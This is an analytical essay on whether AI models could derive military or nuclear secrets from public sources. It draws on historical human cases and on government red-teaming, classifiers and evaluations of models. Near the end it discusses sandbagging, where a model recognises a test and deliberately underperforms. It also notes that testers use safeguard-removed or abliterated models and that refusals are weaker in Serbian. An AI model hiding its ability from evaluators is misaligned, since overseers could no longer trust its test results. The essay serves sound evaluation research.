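The experimenters worked in a laboratory full of people who knew the answers. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the managers tried to stop those people from giving anything away. Support staff were never to volunteer information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that this road does go to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The managers also isolated the team and required it to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a surprised expression could reveal a secret.

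Even so, the team received feedback during the work. They could ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments if they stated exactly what they wanted. The staff returned the results of calculations without the computer programs behind them. Some of the experiments were hypothetical, meaning the team specified a test and the staff replied with a result as though they had performed it. In late 1965, after one such test, the team adopted the second version of one component with small changes.

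These replies could have steered the design by passing on secret knowledge. The ground rules said that the staff must base every experiment on information and techniques in the open literature. If they kept to this, they saved the team labour but told it nothing secret. But a specialist making up a test result already knew how real devices behave, and may have found it hard to put that knowledge aside. If a reply drew on secret tests, any part of the design that relied on it was not derived from public sources. The laboratory put the correspondence in a separate volume, which it classified as secret, so an outsider reading the summary cannot check which replies, if any, drew on such tests.

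Other evidence suggests that the arrangement hindered the team at least as much as it helped. Dobson and Selden thought a major part of the problem was thinking of the right questions, which the staff would not do for them. They also admitted that early on they had postponed some requests and dropped others for fear of looking foolish in front of senior colleagues. Frank added that they had missed the benefit of explaining and defending their ideas to a larger group, as designers in a real programme would.

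The two men also kept a log of everything that might have tipped them off, including the buildings they had entered. In July 1966 Selden overheard a colleague explaining a problem in the next office, caught one revealing word and left. Another time, a department secretary hurried around collecting notices for a seminar, which had apparently gone out before anyone declassified them. The team already had ideas in that area, but they concluded from the commotion that the subject mattered to the laboratory.

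Dobson observed that none of the remarks in the logged conversations would have counted as a possible leak if he had heard them outside the laboratory, from someone who knew nothing about weapons. He and Selden looked for hidden meaning in them only because the speakers knew the secrets. A cleared examiner who talks with a model's operators during a test creates the same problem, and a log this thorough would at least let others judge how much she gave away.

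### The laboratory's verdict

The team submitted its design in December 1966 and made the last corrections in March 1967. In April the laboratory tested the design hypothetically, gave the team the results and held a small party, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The April date is hard to reconcile with the account of the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, in which Dobson and Selden did not learn whether the design could work until after their final briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, Frank then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. On either date, the team learned the result too late for it to influence the design.

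Two laboratory physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique in Frank's report. They used computer programs that the team did not have, and their calculations disagreed with two of the team's figures. At one point they judged that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They also thought that the team had followed its own tastes. It had chosen the harder of two known approaches partly because the problem was more appealing, whereas a real government might have preferred quick results.

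The laboratory's specialists apparently found the design credible but did not accept all of its numbers. It is difficult to say more because the Department of Energy removed most of the substance, including Frank's main conclusions, before releasing the documents. Dobson and colleagues told their audiences that the experiment's existence and success were unclassified, but almost any further detail was secret.

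The department's reviewers also withheld the bibliography and all discussion of the public sources. This matters as much as the missing verdict, because without the sources an outsider can't tell how much of the design the team had read rather than worked out. The reviewers also deleted the contents of a log entry about a possible security leak in the published literature. The laboratory took great care to keep its own secrets from the team, but it could not rule out that somebody had already published one.

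Nobody built the device, although newspaper headlines years later credited the physicists with building a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein objects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that they did not build one in any sense. Under the rules, the team assumed it could have any material made into any shape, so the experiment did not test supply or manufacture. A plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people, according to an estimate in one appendix. The laboratory judged a design on paper, and nobody checked that judgement against a physical test.

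### A student's paper at Princeton

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton University, set out to design a crude nuclear weapon on paper for his independent research project. He had read about Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer who argued that the only real barrier to making such a weapon was getting the material, and he wanted to prove this. Phillips described himself as a below-average student and reasoned that if he could do it, nearly anyone of reasonable intelligence could too.

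The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise the student but told him that he would give him no classified information. This promise was reasonable but a much weaker safeguard than Livermore's, because a supervisor who knows the answers can reveal something in conversation by looking doubtful or by letting a wrong idea pass. Nobody appears to have kept a record that would show whether Dyson did.

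Phillips's sources are a further complication. He worked out some of the physics from first principles and read declassified books and reports, but he also telephoned companies under false pretences to get information. An employee may tell a caller something that the public could not lawfully read. If an important fact came from one of those calls, the paper would be better evidence of Phillips's persistence and nerve than of what the public record contained.

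Dyson also graded the paper. He gave it an A as a student project, which did not establish that the weapon would work. He later wrote that the sketch was "far too sketchy" for the question of whether it would explode to have any meaning. He had been frightened by Phillips's account of how he collected the information, because a twenty-year-old had done it so quickly and with so little effort. On this reading, the paper is good evidence that a student could gather and understand scattered material, but poor evidence that he could derive a working design, which Phillips's argument about any intelligent person required.

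Newspapers paid little attention to the difference. Some of their stories implied that Phillips had built a weapon, and many focused on how he had obtained the "secrets", although he had meant to show that none were left. In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. The attempt shows that somebody thought the paper might be valuable, but not that the design was sound, since the buyer had presumably learned of it from the press.

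Accounts differ on whether the government classified the paper. Zhang and Henderson state in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it did and that it made the paper illegal to distribute, but they don't say who made the decision or when. Wellerstein writes that Dyson himself took the paper out of circulation and that no part of the government, including the FBI, ever seized it. These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because if the paper contained Restricted Data, the law made it secret without anyone having to seize or stamp it. But a formal decision remains unconfirmed, so it would be unwise to treat the paper's supposed classification as proof that Phillips got something right.

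### Howard Morland and *The Progressive*

In early 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read public documents and interviewed scientists and employees of the Department of Energy. His editors wanted to show that official secrecy was oppressive and did not work.

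The government sued to stop publication. Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979) sets out both sides' arguments. The defendants argued that the article contained only data already in the public domain, which any diligent seeker could find. The government accepted that some of it was public but said that the article had a core nobody had published. It argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", which is the compilation effect applied to a private citizen's work.

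Warren sided with the government. He concluded that the article contained concepts he could not find in the public realm, and he stressed the skill Morland needed to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions or make the right educated guesses. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unsuccessful approaches and develop a bomb sooner.

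Warren cited an episode from the late 1930s to show that a simple idea can be hard to find. French physicists had omitted an important effect from an equation about chain reactions, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, though the effect seems elementary now.

Neither side needed to establish how Morland had reached his conclusions. If everything was already public, as the defendants argued, he may have done little more than collect published statements. If the government was right that the core was new, he must have derived it or heard it from somebody. It is hard to dismiss the possibility that he heard it, because some of the people he interviewed worked for the department that kept the secret. They could have helped him by answering directly, correcting him or changing the subject. Warren had only affidavits and legal argument to go on, and the harm publication would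 do was enough to decide the question before him.

He issued a preliminary injunction in March, remarking that as far as he knew no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. The case never reached a final judgment on the merits. According to Middle Tennessee State University's reference article *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the government dropped its case after other newspapers published the secret information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

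### How the government confirmed the article

Before the case went to court, *The Progressive* sent the article to the Department of Energy, which held the classified information, and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials could have declined to comment, but they replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and that they objected only to that portion. They offered to help rewrite it, and anyone who took part would have learned which passages the government considered important.

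The lawsuit revealed more, because to win an injunction the government had to persuade the judge that publication would seriously harm the country. A wrong description of the weapon would have given little reason to suppress the article, so the government had to argue that Morland was substantially right. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, swore in an affidavit for the government that sizeable portions of the text described the essential design and operation of these weapons.

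Warren then included the confirmation in his findings, in the same document that suppressed the article. He wrote that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature, and that "nowhere in the public domain" was there a correct description of the design used in American weapons. Since public sources had suggested several possible designs, a reader of the findings could now conclude that Morland had picked the right one, or something close to it.

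A small calculation shows how much such a reaction can reveal. Suppose a newspaper plans to print that the Marrow Creek works sews 60,000 tents a year, and a reader who hears of the plan thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the figure is right. Suppose also that the army would sue over 90 per cent of correct figures and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the army sues, the chance that the figure is right rises to

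(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

The reader has learned most of the secret without seeing any new evidence about tents. The army could avoid this by reacting the same way to correct and incorrect figures, but then it would have to let correct ones through or go to court over incorrect ones.

The later newspaper stories are weaker evidence than Morland's work of what an outsider can derive unaided. Anyone who worked on the problem after March 1979 knew that a freelance writer had solved at least part of it with interviews and public documents, and that the government took his solution seriously. That knowledge could have helped them decide where to look and when to stop.

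Examiners can give the same kind of confirmation when they test a model. If a cleared examiner ends a session after a particular answer, or asks for one transcript to be locked away, observers learn that the answer was probably close to a secret. If they then help the model try again, its later answer is no longer independent of the answer key. To avoid this, the examiner would have to fix the length of every session in advance and treat all transcripts alike.

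### A human baseline

These cases make it harder to argue that a model which gives a classified answer must have seen a leak. The Livermore team appears to have designed a credible weapon from unclassified sources, so at least some secrets of this kind can be derived. But if new PhDs could do this in the 1960s, a model that does it today does not necessarily reason better than a person. It might be much faster or cheaper, which would matter a great deal for security.

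The baseline also covers a narrower group than Phillips's remark about intelligent people suggests. Asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded at Livermore, Frank suggested they could not. The National Security Archive quotes him as placing the experimenters in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. His answer fits Warren's emphasis on the skill Morland needed. The experiment measured what a few unusually able people could do with years of work and technical support, and the laboratory ran it only once.

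There is also a selection effect. Phillips and Morland became famous because they appeared to succeed, and nobody knows how many students and journalists tried something similar and failed. The Livermore experiment avoids this problem because the laboratory committed to it before knowing the result. Still, one team's success can't establish a success rate. That would require several teams and a report of the failures as well as the successes.

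The Livermore physicists' records are the best reason to think that they derived much of their design. They kept notebooks, put their questions in writing and recorded an early design that they later revised, which they would have had little need to do if they had simply copied the answer. The list of what they read and the replies they received are the most useful records for judging derivation, because these would show where the public sources ended and the team's own work began.

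## Tests run by government experts

The staff at Livermore knew the answers and had to keep them from the three physicists. Cleared experts who test a language model are in a similar position, except that they also ask the questions. They ask about a subject they know from secret documents and check the model's replies against that knowledge, so they can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds right.

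If a government expert typed a question about a real secret into a public chatbot, the question would travel to the developer's computers, and its wording alone might reveal the secret. So the developer supplies a copy of the model, and the government runs it on an isolated system authorized to hold classified material, where the experts can ask whatever they like.

If a model outputs "60,000 tents", an army examiner can immediately confirm the figure, but she can't search the developer's training text for a leak of it.

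### The NNSA tests of Claude

The best-known tests of this kind concern nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, its staff began "red teaming" models made by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Red teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful answers from a model.

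The public learned of this in November 2024 from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that the agency could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests ran in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading commercial model in such an environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business to prepare Claude for government use.

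Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the subject was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations, which could then run their own tests. In a 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that the red teaming had gone on for a year and that the evaluations were continuing. Neither account specifies the number of experts or questions, how often the experts repeated a question, whether they had switched off Claude's refusals, or whether any reply matched classified information.

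### Dangerous answers and derived answers

Both organisations described the tests in terms of risk. Anthropic wrote of "nuclear proliferation risks", and Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios about the need to test AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". An output can be a risk whether the model recalled it, found it or derived it. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement or the press reports on the partnership suggests that the testers tried to tell these cases apart.

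Biden (2024) gave the most detailed public instructions for such tests in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Department of Energy to evaluate the "radiological and nuclear knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of a leading model. A tester could read "knowledge" as recall and "capabilities" as including derivation, but the memorandum defines neither word. It also asked the department to recommend any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a model recalled or derived the data, because the born secret doctrine treats such information as classified from the moment it is created, whatever its source.

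Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden came closer to discussing derivation. He told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect their decisions about declassifying documents, because AI systems had shown they could "extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data". This passage also concerns the protection of files, and he gave no example and did not connect it to the tests of nuclear knowledge.

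Other officials have acted on the same worry. According to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports* (2026), a summary of a Federal News Network report, the Pentagon took down 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its weapons testing office on 30 July 2026 because it feared that adversaries could use AI to turn them into classified intelligence. The removal is good evidence that the Pentagon takes the compilation effect seriously, but officials may have acted as a precaution, without ever having seen a model derive a secret from the reports.

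NNSA's experts may well have studied derivation in private, since weapons specialists would naturally ask about it and would have every reason not to discuss the results. If they did study it, they would have needed more than their answer key, which could not rule out that a model had recalled an answer rather than derived it.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In 2025 Anthropic, NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories announced one product of the partnership, a classifier that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. It is meant to flag conversations that may be part of an attempt to develop a nuclear weapon, but not those about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

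According to Anthropic, NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company needed realistic conversations to test it, but NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They used synthetic prompts instead, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

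The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. An early version of Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reversed the direction of the errors, and the editors corrected it to say that the classifier had labelled 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts benign.

The three figures together reveal how many of the prompts were harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, the only errors are the 5.2 per cent of that share which the classifier missed, so

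1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Flagging none of the 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would still get that result one time in twenty.

That uncertainty matters because most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 100 in every 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

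The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice, but published no error rates for real traffic.

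None of these figures measures what Claude knows. A similar classifier for the Marrow Creek works would flag the question "How many tents does the factory sew?" whether the model answered 60,000, answered six or had never heard of the place. It could score 100 per cent even if the model knew no secrets. Axios described the tool as able to tell a scientist from "a spy probing it for secrets about weapons development", but the model may not have the secrets the spy is asking for.

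The red teaming that informed NNSA's list is also weak evidence that Claude gave dangerous answers. The experts may have put a topic on the list because Claude did alarmingly well on it, or because they already knew a weapons programme would need it.

### Failure for lack of data

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model's quality depends on its training data, so the classifier has no purpose if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets.

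Her argument also applies to the tests. If Claude could not answer NNSA's questions, its training text may have contained too little about the subject. The failure would then reveal little about the quality of the questions and would not show how a model with better data would perform.

Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories similarly said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's mission, because the specialised data are kept inside the laboratories. His team built a prototype model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore train together without exchanging their data. An NNSA programme director said that the agency would need to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. However, the questions in a weapons laboratory's daily work may differ a great deal from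 those in a security test.

Anthropic and NNSA defend the work on more general grounds. Anthropic argues that as models become more capable, someone has to watch whether they can supply dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company can't do this alone because the information is so sensitive. Smith told Axios that NNSA's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to help, and she called the testing a national security imperative. These are good reasons to test, and a classifier with nothing to catch today might be useful with a later model. But they don't answer Khlaaf's main point, since neither Anthropic nor Smith explained how to tell a model that lacks ability from one that lacks data.

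A test of derivation requires the secret to be missing from the model's training text. At Marrow Creek, the model needs two documents, the leaflet with the daily rate and the works calendar. If they were missing from its training text, it may fail even if it reasons well. The examiner can check this by giving the model both documents and repeating the question. She should hide them among several hundred irrelevant ones, because identifying the two that matter is most of the task.

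### Other reasons for a failed test

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its data or reasoning ability, and each reason requires a different control.

| Possible cause of failure | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the public facts it needs | Supply the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones | It succeeds only when it has the documents |
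| The model refuses | Test a version without safeguards | That version answers correctly |
| The testers elicit its ability poorly | Improve the prompts, add tools and time, or train the model further | It succeeds only with this help |
| The testers make too few attempts | Repeat each question a number of times fixed in advance | Correct answers turn up occasionally, but more often than guessing would produce |
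| The model recognises the test and holds back | Put matching questions into ordinary-looking work | It does better on the disguised questions |

Refusal is the easiest of these problems to deal with if the developer cooperates. Even without a special version from the developer, testers can count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses 30 of 40 questions and gets the other ten right, a score of 10 out of 40 would badly misrepresent its ability.

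Poor elicitation is harder to rule out, because a tester can always imagine a better prompt. In his memorandum, Biden told the Department of Energy to test models both without significant modification and, where appropriate, after "fine-tuning", which means further training on chosen examples. Comparing the two versions would give some idea of how much ability the ordinary prompts had failed to reveal. But if the testers train the model on documents close to the secret, they may give it the answer, and its success would no longer show that it could have derived the answer from public sources.

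Testers may need many attempts to find out whether a model can derive an answer. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt will fail ten times in a row about 82 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Even twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. However, a rare success is less alarming for security than a common one, because a spy who asks the same question 50 times may get one right answer and 49 wrong ones, and without an answer key he has to work out which to believe.

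Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *AI sandbagging*, a paper cited in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), argues that language models can underperform strategically. A classified test gives a model plenty of clues that it is being tested, since few ordinary users ask one question after another about weapons. Disguising the questions helps only if the model doesn't recognise them as a test, and equal scores on disguised and undisguised questions could mean that it recognised both.

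The experts can guard against several of these problems by including questions about declassified facts. They would remove the published answers from the documents they supply, as far as possible, and leave the clues. If the model fails on these questions too, the procedure may be flawed, or the model may be unable to make such inferences. If it fails only on the current secrets, the public clues to those secrets may not be enough. Declassified facts are an imperfect test because the model has probably read about them in training.

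### Who may run such tests now

Biden's memorandum gave NNSA the leading role in nuclear tests. Within 120 days, the agency had to try to develop the ability to run rapid tests, both classified and unclassified, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also had to maintain automated evaluations, build an interface for human testers, and find legal and technical ways to move companies' models into its facilities quickly. It would have 30 days after receiving a model to complete a first evaluation. Each year, the Department of Energy would report its findings to the president and judge whether its own methods were adequate.

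Biden assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests on other subjects such as biology and chemistry, but not on nuclear risk.

Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly aims to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It orders standard methods for testing AI systems for national security use and plans for a test range. The public text doesn't require NNSA to test models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. However, it calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which may keep that requirement, or NNSA may continue testing by agreement with the companies.

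Three days earlier, Trump had signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They may not learn the NSA's assessments, which the government will share only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order is the clearest public commitment to classified testing since the NNSA pilot, but it covers only cyber capabilities.

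In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other parts of the government can take part in its evaluations. It also said that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps evaluators distinguish refusal from inability. CAISI did not say whether any of the evaluations were classified or tested whether models could derive classified knowledge from public sources.

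The public may learn less about these evaluations in future. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the June order. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published his letter asking the White House about such reports. In August, congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that CAISI had no permanent director and asked why it had reportedly removed documents about its agreements with companies. His letter also quotes a preliminary evaluation of a Chinese model by CAISI and its British counterpart, so some findings have still become public.

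Secrecy was also a problem before the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

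On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud-computing environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that was the first authorised to process Secret/Restricted Data across the whole agency. NNSA plans to use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for its part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. NNSA did not mention testing models for dangerous knowledge in the announcement, but the system could make such tests easier because examiners could run a model alongside the documents that hold the answers.

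### The report that Mythos "broke into" classified systems

A secret test of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, became news in June 2026. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him this in a private briefing, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

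The Economist printed Warner's remark, and others repeated it with changes. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* changed "our" systems to the NSA's and placed the remark at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. Other people wrote that the NSA had confirmed the story, although the agency had made no public statement. On 21 June Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, explained that he had quoted Warner accurately but the line had lost its context as it spread. The exercise was an authorised test on government networks, and Warner had mentioned it to argue for testing models before release.

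Two days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them within that time. The phrase "broke into" had blurred the difference between finding a vulnerability and using it to gain access.

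The correction relies on one anonymous official, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. It also doesn't establish whether Mythos later exploited any of the weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says that nobody claims the test compromised a real system. Rudd's words to Warner are not public, so an outsider can't tell whether the exaggeration began with Rudd, Warner or a misunderstanding between them.

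A similar rumour that a model had derived classified knowledge would be harder to correct. Officials could explain the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it without naming the flaw. But if a senator announced that a model had worked out a nuclear secret, officials could hardly explain how close its answer had come without revealing something about the secret.

The Mythos exercise was a cyber test in which the model examined classified computers, and nobody has reported that it worked out any of the information stored on them. Officials may well have classified the weaknesses it found, but Mythos found them by examining the systems directly, not by deriving them from public sources.

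## Tests built without access to classified material

A tester without a security clearance can ask a language model about weapons or military plans but can't check its answers against classified information. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the December 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. It had used only unclassified information in its nuclear and radiological tests, and it wrote that a comprehensive assessment would require work with the Department of Energy. RAND (2024) also reported that it used no classified information in its red-team study of how language models might help people plan biological attacks, and that it did not consider clearances when choosing researchers.

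Testers without access to classified material build substitute tests, which use unclassified material in place of secrets. How much the results can be trusted depends on what the testers could not know.

### What an uncleared tester lacks

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out whether models can derive the secrets of the Marrow Creek tent works. She gives them only the clues about canvas, and one model answers 60,000 tents a year while another answers 48,000. She can check the arithmetic, but the models assumed different sizes for an army tent, and she doesn't know the real size. If she does the calculation herself and gets 59,800, that only shows that she and the first model assumed the same tent size.

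She also does not know which facts are secret. She might ask what colour the tents are, and a model might work out from a dye merchant's invoices and a thread company's order book that they are dark green. If the army never classified the colour, the model has reasoned well but has not derived a secret. Combining invoices takes the same skill either way, but facts that nobody has tried to hide usually leave more traces than facts an army protects, so a test made up of them is probably too easy. She could also make the opposite mistake and ask, as a harmless warm-up question, how many pegs are supplied with each tent, when the army may have classified the number because it reveals what kind of ground the tents are for.

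Without an answer key, she may try to judge the model's reasoning instead, but a model can reason sensibly from true facts and still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. Suppose she asks why the works has started buying white canvas. The model finds that the army has advertised for ski instructors and rented a mountain hut, and concludes that the works is making winter tents. She confirms each fact and sees nothing wrong with the steps. Only someone who knows the answer, such as an army examiner, would notice that the conclusion is false, because the canvas is for field hospitals.

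Marking answers by how convincing they are can greatly distort a score. Suppose a grader without access to classified material marks 40 answers this way. One model derives 12 correct answers, gives 18 convincing but wrong ones and writes nonsense for the other 10. Another derives only 2 correct answers, gives 28 convincing but wrong ones and also writes nonsense for 10. Both models would score 30 out of 40.

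The researcher also can't measure how hard her questions are. If she asks which town the works will move to next year and the model can't answer, the question may have been impossible because the army left no public trace of its plans. Or a land register may show that a company with an army address bought a large shed in the town, and a patient clerk could have found the record. Someone who already knew the town could search for such traces and count how many documents a solver would need, but the researcher doesn't know which town it is. She can give the question to capable people, but if they disagree, she can't tell who is right.

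### What a knowledgeable outsider can judge

Experts without clearances can catch gross errors. OPB's *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science* (2023) reported that a chatbot got basic rocket equations wrong and that image generators produced badly flawed pictures of rocket engines. The equations are in textbooks, so any rocket engineer could reject the answers. The same engineer could point out unworkable parts in a model's drawing of a secret missile's engine, but could not tell whether a plausible drawing matched the real one.

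A historian such as Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy through the public record, would face the same limit with a chatbot's diagram of a weapon. He could reject a diagram that contradicted declassified documents, but if it agreed with them, the model might have copied it. A test of derivation depends mostly on details that the documents lack, and he would have no way to tell whether the model had derived those correctly or invented them.

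Even a gross error in a diagram is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (August 2026) remarked that AI systems produce impressive texts and pictures but still make bad mistakes when labelling pictures. A model that mislabels a part might describe the same part correctly in words, so a tester who relies on diagrams will probably underestimate the model's knowledge.

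*ChatGPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes informal trials on subjects closer to nuclear weapons. The chatbot gave a surprising number of accurate facts about arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. It also identified companies that supply fuel for a Russian type of power reactor and offered a "plausible" design for a molten-salt reactor. The treaty facts and supplier names required only recall, and a reader can look them up. The design is harder to assess. Engineers have published molten-salt designs for decades, so the model may have adapted one, and "plausible" only means that a knowledgeable reader found no obvious mistake. The Center cautioned that anyone not exceptionally well versed in the specifics will have trouble judging such output.

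### Tests of dangerous help

Developers usually want to know whether a model could help someone do harm, and testers can investigate that without classified information. The system card OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 included three pages on weapons proliferation. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023), OpenAI had invited outside experts to explore whether the model could "provide the necessary information to proliferators" of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. One was Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. A model can provide necessary information by repeating a textbook, so these tests covered recall at least as much as derivation.

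The o1 tests were also based on unclassified material, and a model could answer them by recalling nuclear engineering knowledge or applying known methods. A high score would show that the model knew the public side of the subject well, but not whether it could go beyond the public record, because the answers did not go beyond it either.

OpenAI's later biology test, which uses scientists' unpublished laboratory procedures, is better designed for this purpose. The testers had an answer key because the answers were not classified, and the model could not have copied them from the web. However, finding an error in a procedure mostly means applying known methods to an unfamiliar case. The model receives the whole procedure, so it does not have to assemble a hidden fact from scattered documents.

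Before releasing Apertus 1.5, its developers ran more informal tests by hand, which Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*. Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers tested the ordinary models by posing as a user with innocent interests over several conversations. They also tested "abliterated" versions, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. They ran each test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and found that the models refused less often in Serbian.

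For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, the researchers assumed an attacker working at home. They excluded biological weapons because these require specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because such an attacker could hardly obtain or assemble the components. This is reasonable for models of this size, but it means the results have no bearing on nuclear secrets. Without refusals, the models wrote realistic-looking instructions, but none contained enough information for assembly at home or added anything to what is on the web. In a separate test of military and dual-use knowledge (which has both civilian and military uses), neither version gave any useful information in the cases examined.

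Xu and colleagues do not give the number of cases, which makes the result hard to interpret. If they examined ten cases and saw no useful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. After 300 such cases, it could be no higher than about 1 per cent. (Both figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence.)

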